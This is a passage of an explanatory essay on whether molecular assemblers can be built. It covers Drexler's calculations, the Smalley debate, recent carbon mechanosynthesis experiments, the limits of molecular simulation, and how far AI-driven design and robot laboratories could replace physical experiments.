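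Physical limits may restrict how many times the loop could usefully repeat. Drexler expected progress in many fields to rise steeply and then stop at the limits of natural law. Phoenix estimated that, by several measures, the products of even his primitive factory would be within a factor of ten of the theoretical limits. If he was right, later generations of assemblers could improve those products by at most about ten times, and most of the leap would come from the first working nanofactory and the designs already prepared for it. Even at these performance limits, though, there would still be a vast number of different devices to design.

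## Can assemblers be built, and is design what is missing?

Drexler's and Phoenix's plans start from a working assembler, and two routes to building one have been proposed. One begins with biological molecules that fold or assemble themselves in water. The other begins with a microscope probe that moves atoms on a hard surface.

### From proteins or from probe tips

Drexler proposed the protein route in 1981, in the first scientific paper on what he later called nanotechnology. He noticed that proteins already work as motors, cables, driveshafts, pumps and conveyor belts (*Nanotechnology's spring*, Works in Progress, 2022). Designing a new protein means choosing the order of its amino acids, and ribosomes can then build it. A human ribosome adds about two amino acids per second, while a tabletop synthesiser takes about two and a half minutes to add one.

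Protein machines work only in water and within narrow limits of temperature and pressure. Drexler wanted to use them to build a second generation of machines from stiffer, inorganic materials that would work dry, possibly in a vacuum. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a device he had in mind for the early stages, a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in liquid. Motors controlled by light would move its head about a nanometre at a time to uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would stick there. A nanometre is more than six times the length of a bond between carbon atoms, so this printer could place blocks but not single atoms.

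Protein and DNA design have advanced a lot since 1981, but the step from soft machines to hard ones is doubtful. Richard Jones, a physicist who prefers the soft route, told GiveWell he was sceptical that it could lead to hard machines. Living cells prove that soft molecular machines work, but not that a dry one made of diamond would. Works in Progress makes the same point with birds, which proved that heavy things can fly, although aeroplanes work on different principles.

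The other route starts with hard materials. A scanning probe microscope holds a very sharp tip a fraction of a nanometre or so above a surface, close enough to detect single atoms and to push or pull them. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about this approach. The microscope offers very precise positioning from the start, but it has one tip, works slowly, and cannot make another microscope.

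### What *Nanosystems* calculates

Drexler makes his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis and a course he taught at Stanford. The book uses known physics to calculate how well machine parts made of diamond-like material would perform. By its figures, a device could carry out more than a million reactions per second, and a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object, or double its own equipment, in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

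One of the basic calculations concerns heat, which makes every molecular part shake. The typical sideways error of a tool tip is

σ = √(k_B × T ÷ k_s)

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k_s is the stiffness of the arm that holds the tip. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, or roughly an eighth of a carbon–carbon bond. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres from its target. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about six times in a million. With an arm twice as stiff, it happens about three times in a hundred billion. Small gains in stiffness make an enormous difference, which is a good reason to want diamond.

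The formula covers only one kind of failure, though. A tip in exactly the right place can still break the wrong bond. *Nanosystems* also leaves most of the assembler undesigned. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, notes that the book has detailed designs for low-level parts such as gears and rods, but only two high-level designs for a machine that copies itself. The book uses the speed and freedom of movement of such a machine's arms to estimate how fast it could work, but doesn't give the sequence of reactions that would turn raw chemicals into a second machine.

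### The argument with Smalley

Chemists had doubts before the book came out. In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), the MIT chemist Robert Silby objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Garfinkel added that a single atom would stick to a robot arm, and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that he had sometimes used loose language about building atom by atom. He said assemblers would generally position reactive groups of atoms to within a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece.

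Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, made the objections famous in *Scientific American* in 2001, calling them "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". In a reaction, neighbouring atoms pull on one another, so in Smalley's view an assembler would need many arms to control them all, and arms made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. The arm's atoms would also bond to whatever they carried and often fail to release it in the right place. He concluded that self-copying mechanical nanobots were impossible.

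Drexler, with Freitas, Merkle and others, replied later that year that many reactions involve only two partners, and that a machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other on a single tool. They accepted that some tools would stick, but saw no reason why all would. They also argued that neither problem can be a fundamental barrier, because the ribosome builds proteins by positioning molecules and suffers from neither.

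The last exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared in a chemists' magazine in December 2003 (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, a concession that Drexler's Foresight Institute emphasized. But he asked how a nanobot would obtain and repair its enzymes. He said that enzymes work in water, and that biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler said his machines needed no enzymes or liquid, because they would keep reactive molecules apart until they were meant to react. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together in this way would usually give the wrong product. Six months later, in a letter reported in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler complained that scientists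 endorsed Smalley's conclusion but none would endorse his new argument that controlled synthesis requires water.

I think Drexler had the stronger argument about impossibility, since one working ribosome refutes the claim that positioning molecules can never work. But a ribosome forms a single type of bond, between amino acids that other enzymes have prepared. We can infer little from it about whether a dry tool could build diamond, how many different reactions an assembler would need, or how often those reactions would fail. Neither man had an experiment that could answer those questions.

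The US National Research Council examined Drexler's calculations in 2006, in a review of the government's nanotechnology programme that Congress had requested. GiveWell quotes its main findings. The committee identified no specific technical flaw in the calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. It said that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." The committee found Drexler's work hard to evaluate because the questions itddressed were "outside the mainstream of both conventional science" and conventional engineering. It recommended funding experiments that would link to the abstract models.

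Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, and said it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it covered the subject in only parts of two pages and relied on very few sources.

### What probe tips have built

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had dragged 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM". They worked at 4 kelvin, and the atoms only rested on the metal. In 2000 a group in Berlin used a probe tip and electric current to carry out every step of a chemical reaction, splitting two molecules and joining the pieces. In 2008 a group in Japan swapped single atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature.

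Diamond has been much harder. Freitas and Merkle published a set of nine molecular tools in 2008, with computed reactions for building diamond and for making more of the tools. Moriarty won a British grant the same year to test such ideas. His group flipped pairs of atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone, but no one has reported making a piece of diamond by mechanosynthesis.

The closest approach so far comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose published work lists both Freitas and Merkle as authors. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company bonded pairs of carbon atoms to silicon at chosen places. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp tip above a flat surface. CBN reverses this. Its researchers scatter tall molecules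 over a silicon wafer, each standing on three legs with two carbon atoms at the top under a protective iodine atom. A silicon chip hangs above them, and the carbon is added to a small flat face on the chip. Each standing molecule acts as the sharp tip and also carries the carbon.

To place one pair of carbon atoms, the researchers:

- remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating with pulses of voltage, which leaves two reactive spots;
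- knock the iodine off one of the standing molecules;
- turn off the voltage and bring the chip towards the molecule, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt and taking an image after each one;
- stop when the image changes, which indicates that the carbon pair has bonded to the chip and broken away from the molecule.

They then move on to a fresh molecule. They placed nine pairs this way, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also attached new pairs to ones already in place, producing chains of four carbon atoms. The single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

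A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports work on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. On this surface, the same type of molecule left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers made a new version of the molecule intended only to pull out silicon atoms, and used it to remove about ten of them in an L shape.

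| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared spot | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend its neighbour as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
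| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These are a company's claims about its own technology. Everyone who wrote the second paper works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on parts of the method and keeps the data private. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Future Timeline (2026) covered the carbon experiments. The researchers also use microscope images and simulations to infer what they have built, although several kinds of evidence agree.

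If the results hold up, they answer the sticky-fingers objection for at least one reaction in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. The tool released its carbon 93 per cent of the time, which is very poor for an assembler. At that rate, a hundred pairs placed in a row without correcting any mistakes would all be right about one time in a thousand. Across all 351 attempts in the first four rows, about one in 15 failed. Phoenix wanted no more than one error in 25 million operations, a rate about 1.7 million times lower. His figure is for a machine that cannot check its results, whereas CBN's researchers can look at each result and sometimes repair it, as they did when they removed a stray silicon atom. The new tool never failed, but 163 successes in a row show only that its error rate is probably below about 2 per cent.

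The low temperature also helps. By the formula above, cooling an arm from room temperature to 4 kelvin reduces its shaking as much as making it 75 times stiffer would. This makes the results at 77 kelvin encouraging, but nobody at CBN has yet reported doing the same at room temperature.

Speed is another problem, and here AI has begun to help. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that was trained to push carbon monoxide molecules across copper by reinforcement learning, in which successful moves earn a reward. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported the work this September. The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, according to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, and electrons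 moved through the pattern much as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The job took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours, or about 100 seconds per operation, and a person still had to repair the microscope tip at times. Drexler's assembler would be a hundred million times faster, and it would form strong bonds, whereas these molecules only slid across the metal.

### Would more design work help?

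Freitas and Merkle make the best-developed case for designing an assembler before anyone can build it. They argue that technologies don't arrive on a fixed schedule. In 1919 Robert Goddard described how to send a small payload to the Moon, and such early designs later gave governments the confidence to pay for the attempt. Freitas and Merkle think that attempt could have started decades sooner. They also believe a better search of the possible designs could have produced the relay computer almost a century earlier. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer by 1834, but in 1878 a committee of British scientists declined to recommend building it, partly because the design was incomplete and nobody knew what it would cost.

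They don't expect anyone to build the first design as drawn. Experimenters would reply that they could make components A and B but that C was far beyond them, and the designers would change C. After enough rounds, the design would be simple enough to build with existing tools. This sensible approach would suit automated engineering well, because a fast design system could produce the next version as soon as the criticism arrived.

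But anyone who had thought of a relay computer in the 1850s could have bought the relays. An assembler's equivalent of a relay is a reaction that works every time, and for decades no experiment showed that even one of the proposed reactions worked. Damian Allis, a computational chemist at CBN, wrote after the carbon results that he had been working on the theory for more than 22 years, so in his case, at least, design was far ahead of experiment.

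CBN's papers also show how design and measurement depend on each other. When the chip pulls away from the original tool molecule, either the carbon-germanium bond or the carbon-silicon bond can break. Blue and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, too close to predict with confidence which would break, so only an experiment could show what happened. The researchers then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the first figure to 5.488 electronvolts. The new tool behaved as they had hoped. Designers can clearly improve a tool deliberately, but it helps a great deal to know first how the old one fails.

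A complete assembler would need far more of this. Szabo reports Tim May's objection that it is easy to count vaguely specified operations but very hard to design a machine that works correctly through every physical state along the way, and there might be trillions of them. It is like designing the whole metabolism of a bacterium, which has thousands of different reactions that biologists had still not fully mapped. Szabo adds that a self-copying machine has to make all its own parts, and the equipment for making the last 1 per cent of them may itself need new parts, which need new equipment, and so on.

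Szabo answers May with the automated search he proposed for assemblers. Diamond-like structures are simple and regular compared with living cells, so a designer could specify the problem for the software fairly easily. An assembler would also repeat many of its steps. A machine building a block of diamond might use the same few reactions millions of times, and its designers would not have to work out each repetition separately.

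Repetition helps less if a reaction changes with its surroundings, and CBN's success rates suggest that it can. Extending a carbon pair worked 92 per cent of the time when its neighbour was another pair, and 84 per cent when the neighbour was already a four-carbon chain. The samples are too small to be sure the difference is real, but in the second case the researchers also repeatedly got a particular unwanted structure. They offer two explanations and say further work is needed to tell which is right. If two neighbouring chains can cause this problem, May's worry about all the intermediate states seems reasonable. A million engineer-years of design might produce a long list of such side reactions and ways around them, but someone would still have to find out which ones happen.

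Testing could take a very long time with present instruments. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 25 million times, an experimenter needs about 75 million consecutive successes. At Oak Ridge's 100 seconds per operation, testing a single reaction would occupy one microscope for nearly 240 years, or 240 microscopes for about a year. Better theory could reduce the number of tests, and a machine that checks its own work could tolerate more errors. Faster probes, or thousands working in parallel, would help even more. Computers might speed up the design of those probes, but people would have to build them with ordinary tools.

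In interviews with GiveWell, Drexler and Richard Jones gave different reasons for the field's slow progress. Drexler blamed disagreement about whether assemblers are feasible and which route to take. Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard, though he acknowledged that ambitious, uncertain projects are hard to fund. He estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a well-funded effort with an agreed plan might succeed within a decade. No effort on that scale followed, so the lack of an assembler today doesn't show that they were wrong.

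The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), accepts that physics allows everything Drexler describes, and calls him one of his heroes. But he argues that we can't tell how fast a technology will develop from where it could end up, and he finds no argument in Drexler's books for a sudden arrival. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries left. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 years.

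A reader replied that this might be right if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. This is a smaller version of the million-year claim, and a fair reply to anyone who simply extends the past pace into the future. How much machine intelligence would shorten Hanson's centuries depends on how much of that time would have gone into thinking. The evidence from Ottawa and Oak Ridge suggests that a large part of it goes into finding out what atoms do through slow, successive trials. Faster designers would save most of that time only if they could calculate the answers instead.

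## How far can calculation replace experiment?

Drexler expected calculation to replace most testing once engineers could build with atomic precision. He argued that engineers test things largely because bulk materials are unpredictable. Two steel bars from the same mill differ in their grains, impurities and tiny cracks, and a bar tends to break at its worst flaw, which does not appear on any drawing. So engineers break samples and make the part thicker than their calculations require. Two molecules with the same structure have no such differences, apart from isotopes, so a measurement on one holds for all of them. Machines made of such parts would behave as calculated far more often, and cell-sized apparatus could run millions of the remaining tests.

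The second half of this argument assumes that assemblers already exist. The first half mostly does too, because nobody can yet make a whole machine out of precisely placed atoms. Today's instruments are bulk products. An ordinary microscope tip, for example, ends in a cluster of atoms that differs from tip to tip and can change during an experiment.

CBN Nano Technologies avoided this problem by using identical standing molecules as its tips. This provides a small part of the precision Drexler envisioned, before any assembler exists, and makes a tool's success rate worth measuring. Even so, the same type of molecule was far less reliable on bare silicon than on the coated surface. Even when an engineer knows where every atom starts, predicting where it will end up requires solving or approximating the quantum mechanics.

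### Why molecules are hard to simulate

Physicists have known the equation since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published it. It governs how electrons behave, and electrons determine which bonds form and break. But electrons repel one another, so a program cannot work out their positions one at a time. It needs a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. If the program divides space into K points along each of three dimensions, then for N electrons

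numbers to store = K^(3N)

On a coarse grid of ten points per dimension, one electron needs a thousand numbers and two need a million. The 28 electrons in a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a million times more memory could handle two more electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. Coupled cluster, the usual standard for accuracy, takes time that grows with about the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long. The most widely used method is density functional theory, or DFT, which replaces the separate electrons with a single cloud whose density varies from place to place. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal explains in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)* that DFT has to replace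 an important part of the equation with an approximate term called a functional. Even the best methods can get some properties of a material wrong by 10 per cent or more.

Suppose DFT takes one minute for a crystal with 100 outer electrons, the ones that form bonds, and that its time grows with the third power of the number of electrons. Suppose also that a more accurate method takes 100 minutes for the same crystal, and that its time grows with the fourth power.

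| Outer electrons | DFT (third power) | More accurate method (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Drexler's assembler arm would have about a million atoms. If they were all carbon, with four outer electrons each, a DFT calculation on the whole arm would take more than 100 million years. But only the few hundred atoms near the reaction need this treatment, and simpler mechanics can handle the rest. The table shows that a million times more computing lets DFT treat only 100 times as many electrons, the fourth-power method about 32 times as many, and coupled cluster about seven times as many. A designer who thinks a million times faster does not automatically get even these gains, because thinking faster does not speed up the computer that runs the simulation.

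Accuracy matters as much as size. The rate of a reaction depends on the energy barrier E that the atoms have to cross:

rate ∝ e^(−E ÷ (k_B × T))

At room temperature, k_B × T is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.2 by more than 2,000. Errors of this size are common in DFT. When two reactions compete, as they do at the end of a tool, such an error can make the calculation predict the wrong one. The calculated strengths of the two bonds in CBN's original tool differed by only 0.029 electronvolts. The simplest functionals also miss most of the van der Waals attraction between surfaces that touch without bonding, so chemists add corrections for it. This attraction matters a great deal in a molecular bearing.

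One proposed tool shows how much the choice of approximation can matter. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes a calculation by the nanofactory collaboration that Freitas and Merkle led. The tool was a small carbon cage in which two germanium atoms held a pair of carbon atoms, designed to leave the pair on a diamond surface. According to DFT, the pair would bond readily to the diamond. But pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and it was easier to tear the pair off the surface again than to leave it there. When the researchers simulated the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

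A later paper from the same programme called this analysis too simple and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* says this result seems very unlikely, although titotal admits not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. A reader of the post suggested that atomic vibrations, which the first calculation may have neglected, could explain the difference. Predicted success rates for the same tool therefore ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. CBN's measurements fall within that range, but they are for a different molecule on silicon, and nobody has tried the original tool on diamond.

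### Learning the forces from data

For many purposes a designer needs only the forces between atoms and can ignore the electrons. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a program that predicts those forces directly. Its makers run DFT on many atomic arrangements and train a neural network to reproduce the results. A simulation then moves the atoms in very small steps, using the network to recalculate the forces after each one.

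Learned potentials are the clearest success of machine learning in the field. At a conference on simulation methods that titotal attended, about a quarter of the invited talks were entirely about machine learning, and all three professors on a panel named learned potentials when asked about promising uses of AI. According to a review that titotal quotes, simulating the motion of an aspirin molecule at coupled-cluster accuracy was unthinkable ten years earlier. Now a potential trained on a couple of hundred reference calculations can do it, and some work that once needed a supercomputer runs on a laptop.

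The training sets have grown to more than 100 million DFT calculations in Open Molecules 2025, which Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released in May 2025. The calculations covered systems of up to 350 atoms and took about six billion processor-hours, or about 60 each. According to the Berkeley laboratory, potentials trained on such data run about 10,000 times as fast as DFT. Their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so a system ten times larger takes about ten times as long, whereas DFT would take a thousand times as long.

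Simulations are still much slower than the machines they model. Each step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Drexler's assembler would place an atom every microsecond, so simulating one placement would take a billion steps. Even at a thousand steps per second, that would take about 12 days, a trillion times longer than the placement itself. Designers can skip most of the arm's travel and simulate only the moment of contact. But once a machine of this kind exists, running it will usually be the fastest way to find out what it does.

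Accuracy is the other limit. A potential trained on DFT inherits DFT's errors, and it may do worse on arrangements unlike those in its training data. Bowen Deng and colleagues at Berkeley tested three general-purpose potentials in 2024 and found that all of them underestimated the forces when atoms moved far from their resting positions, because most of the training examples were close to rest. A mechanosynthesis tool works by stretching bonds until they break, so its designers would need the potential to be accurate in exactly these cases. Deng and colleagues could correct much of the error with very little extra data, but designers have to know that they need this data, and it also comes from approximate calculations.

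Others have tried to improve DFT itself. DeepMind published a machine-learned functional in 2021. titotal reports that when another group tried it on a wider set of materials, it was fairly accurate for about 70 per cent of them and gave no answer for the rest. Microsoft's Skala functional of 2025 did better, with errors of around 0.04 electronvolts in the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, which is accurate enough for much of chemistry. But small molecules near rest are much easier to model than a reactive tool pressed against a crystal.

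### How many experiments would a superintelligence need?

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* rejects the idea that better theory will make experiment unnecessary. The equations allow only approximations, and much laboratory work happens at human speed. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why experiments failed. The cause may be a colleague contaminating the samples, which no simulation would reveal. An AI learning the board game Go can play 100,000 games a minute, but it cannot do chemistry at anything like that rate.

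The post's main evidence is the history of the nanofactory collaboration. Its members hoped to finish the first three stages of their plan by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of them worked on theory. The one experimental team, Moriarty's, gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is so hard to image that the researchers could not have told whether a carbon pair had landed on it. Apparently only one group had ever imaged it. The calculations about which tool would work best on diamond were useless until somebody solved the separate problem of imaging. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever came.

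Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments. The article *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* on the book's website accepts that thinking a thousand times faster would not make technology advance a thousand times faster. But they think reasoning can often replace a test. A better thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or may find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests at once instead of one good one, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever theory is true.

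*If Anyone Builds It* describes nanotechnology engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and does not expect the testing phase to be very long. But it also says, on the same page, that a first idea for a very new and complex design is almost certain to run into trouble somewhere.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The 60-year guess assumes the current pace, and titotal's discussion of AI covers mainly the next decade or so, without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine minds running 10,000 times faster than ours. One reader complained that the post never addresses superintelligence, and another pointed out that a simulation lasting weeks is no great obstacle to a machine that can wait. The two sides also disagree about how much of the answer lies in data people have already collected.

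General relativity is the best example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Einstein's theory explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not, so a careful thinker had good reason to accept it before astronomers first tested it on new data, during the eclipse of 1919. But the theory left almost nothing to adjust, and Einstein could work out its consequences for Mercury by hand. For molecules, physicists already have the law, but it is difficult to work out what follows from it for a particular tool and surface.

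Protein structure is closer to the assembler problem, and it supports both sides. Simulating the folding of a typical protein from physics alone was too slow to be practical. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the folded shape in minutes, and it has saved experimenters months of work on many proteins. It learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over decades. Yudkowsky was right that cleverness could get round a calculation that looked impossible. But mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection of results to learn from, since CBN's experiments number in the hundreds.

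The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories now rely on simulation to judge whether the old ones still work. They check those simulations against records of more than a thousand explosions and have stayed close to tested designs.

If Anyone Builds It also compares software with space probes. Programmers release things that half work and then repair them, because changes are easy to make. A space probe gets one launch, so its builders take great care to get it right beforehand. But much of that care consists of tests on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly at its first attempt in space, after ground tests had found problems that thought alone had missed, including tears in its sunshield and fasteners that came loose when engineers shook it.

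Engineers can build for every possibility when there are few of them. By the site's account, GPS engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. If an assembler design depends on 20 uncertain reactions, each with two possible outcomes, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, or just over a million. A system that could do a million engineer-years of work could perhaps draw up a version for each, but building them all would take an assembler, the machine being designed.

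The Human Genome Project is their example of clever people removing a bottleneck. Researchers expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods allowed them to do most of the mapping in the last two years. The late acceleration was impressive, but the whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned. The improvement also came from reading DNA faster, because nobody could have deduced the sequence by thinking.

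The ten months that Moriarty's team spent on diamond do not entirely support titotal's argument, either. If hardly anyone had ever imaged the surface, a designer who had read every paper on the subject might have started with silicon. titotal's 2023 post also described this kind of research as fairly dead and placing a single carbon pair as too hard. Within three years, CBN reported placing hundreds of pairs on silicon. That is at most the first stage of the collaboration's four-stage plan, but it came sooner than the post's tone would suggest.

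On this evidence, a superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would be surprising if it needed none. Calculation works best when there are many measurements of similar systems, and there are almost none for the first assembler. If even a few prototypes were unavoidable, the project would take longer than a month.

### Robot laboratories

In easier problems, calculation already reduces the number of experiments by ruling out poor candidates before anyone makes them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Benefits And Limits Of Using ML For Materials Discovery* describes a search for molecules that release acid under ultraviolet light, a kind chipmakers use to print circuits. Machine learning cut the number of final-stage candidates a hundredfold, and a human toxicologist then chose which to make. Dairaghi (2026), *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*,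 describes how a group led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute screened a long list of possible crystals for about $2.50 in electricity per compound identified. The group chose six to pursue and reported one new crystal.

Predictions now take so little effort to produce that they accumulate untested. DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and judged 380,000 of them to be the most stable. titotal reports that DeepMind matched 736 of its structures to entries in a database of measured crystals to show that the method worked. Those matches don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest. A predicted structure also doesn't include instructions for making the material, and *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* says its author knows of no new material that has come out of GNoME.

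Robots could help with the backlog. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software chooses a compound and proposes a recipe based on published ones. A robot arm mixes and heats the powders, and the laboratory then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, which shows how atoms are arranged from the angles at which they scatter X-rays. If the recipe fails, the software suggests another. The A-Lab averaged 21 experiments a day without human help, according to *自主科學發現的時代* (2026), a self-published Chinese book on autonomous science.

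The first version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists objected almost at once. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. They said the automated reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions also gave each element its own place in the crystal, although elements in real compounds often share places at random. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

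According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In January 2026 his group published a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They confirmed 36 of 40 successes by hand, called the other four inconclusive, and dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science, and removed the word from the title.

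So the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, using about ten experiments for each. That is still a good demonstration of automated chemistry. The robots took 17 days, but agreeing on what they had made took nearly 26 months. Most of that was the ordinary slowness of scientific publishing, and no one was working on it full time. But it shows that when experiments get faster, the delay can move to interpreting the results. Dairaghi reports that the group's newer software sends ambiguous results to a human expert, which should make the answers more reliable but will take some of the expert's time.

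Chemistry in liquids is easier to automate. By 2024 a group that included Milad Abolhasani had used a robot laboratory to learn more about a catalytic reaction in five days than researchers usually learn in six months, or about 36 times faster, according to Human Progress' *Self-Driving Labs Are the New AI Asset*. In 2025 his laboratory at North Carolina State University described a system that continuously varies the mixture flowing through a tube and takes a reading every half second. Consecutive readings come from nearly identical experiments, so the group claimed at least ten times more data than before, although the raw count would suggest thousands of times more.

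The largest run of this kind came in early 2026 from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them in a handful of rounds, though people still handled the reagents. The cost of the protein fell by about 40 per cent. At the A-Lab's pace, the same number of experiments would have taken nearly five years, but the A-Lab heats powders in a furnace, which is much slower than mixing drops of liquid.

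None of these systems performs anything like probe experiments in a vacuum at 4 kelvin. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the weak point in autonomous discovery is now the connection between models and better laboratory results, rather than a lack of powerful models. Companies such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are trying to build that connection.

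### Tests that cannot run side by side

Adding robots shortens a test programme only if the tests don't depend on each other's results. GPT-5's mixtures within a round could be tested on the same plate, but each round had to wait for the previous round's results.

Some tests are slow no matter how many machines are available. To find out whether a metal part survives a billion bends, a machine that bends it 100 times a second needs 116 days. More machines could test more parts at once, but each test would still take 116 days. A faster test exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Ultrasonic machines shake a sample 20,000 times a second and finish in about 14 hours. But the shaking also heats the sample, and some metals behave differently at that speed, so engineers have to check the quick test against slow ones before they trust it. Molecular machines might be faster to test, because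 a part that moves a million times a second would complete a billion cycles in about 17 minutes.

Engineers speed up ageing by raising the temperature. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions go twice as fast for every 10-degree rise, so at 40 degrees above room temperature a plastic would age 16 times faster, and ten years of wear would take seven and a half months. This works as long as the heat speeds up the same reactions that age the plastic at room temperature. If it starts a different one, the result may be precise, but it doesn't measure how the plastic ages at room temperature.

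Clinical trials involve both kinds of waiting. Suppose a trial has to record 500 heart attacks, and 2 per cent of its patients have one each year. With 5,000 patients that takes five years, and with 50,000 it takes six months. Enrolling more patients shortens this wait, but if the drug damages the liver only after three years, the six-month trial will miss the damage however many patients it has.

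## How much of chip design do computers do today?

Chip design is the closest existing example of Drexler's loop, because better chips make better computers for designing the next chips. Since the 1990s, software has done most of the work of turning a chip's logic into a layout, and in 2026 AI agents designed complete small processors from short written instructions. People still decide what a chip is for and check the design, and manufacturing it then takes months.

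Simulation is also more reliable for chips than for molecules. Digital logic follows exact rules, and each factory measures its own transistors and gives designers the measurements in a process design kit.

### From specification to tape-out

Engineers start with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use. They then describe the logic, usually in a language such as Verilog. Verilog code looks like a computer program but describes circuits that all work at the same time. The remaining steps turn this description into a pattern that a factory can print.

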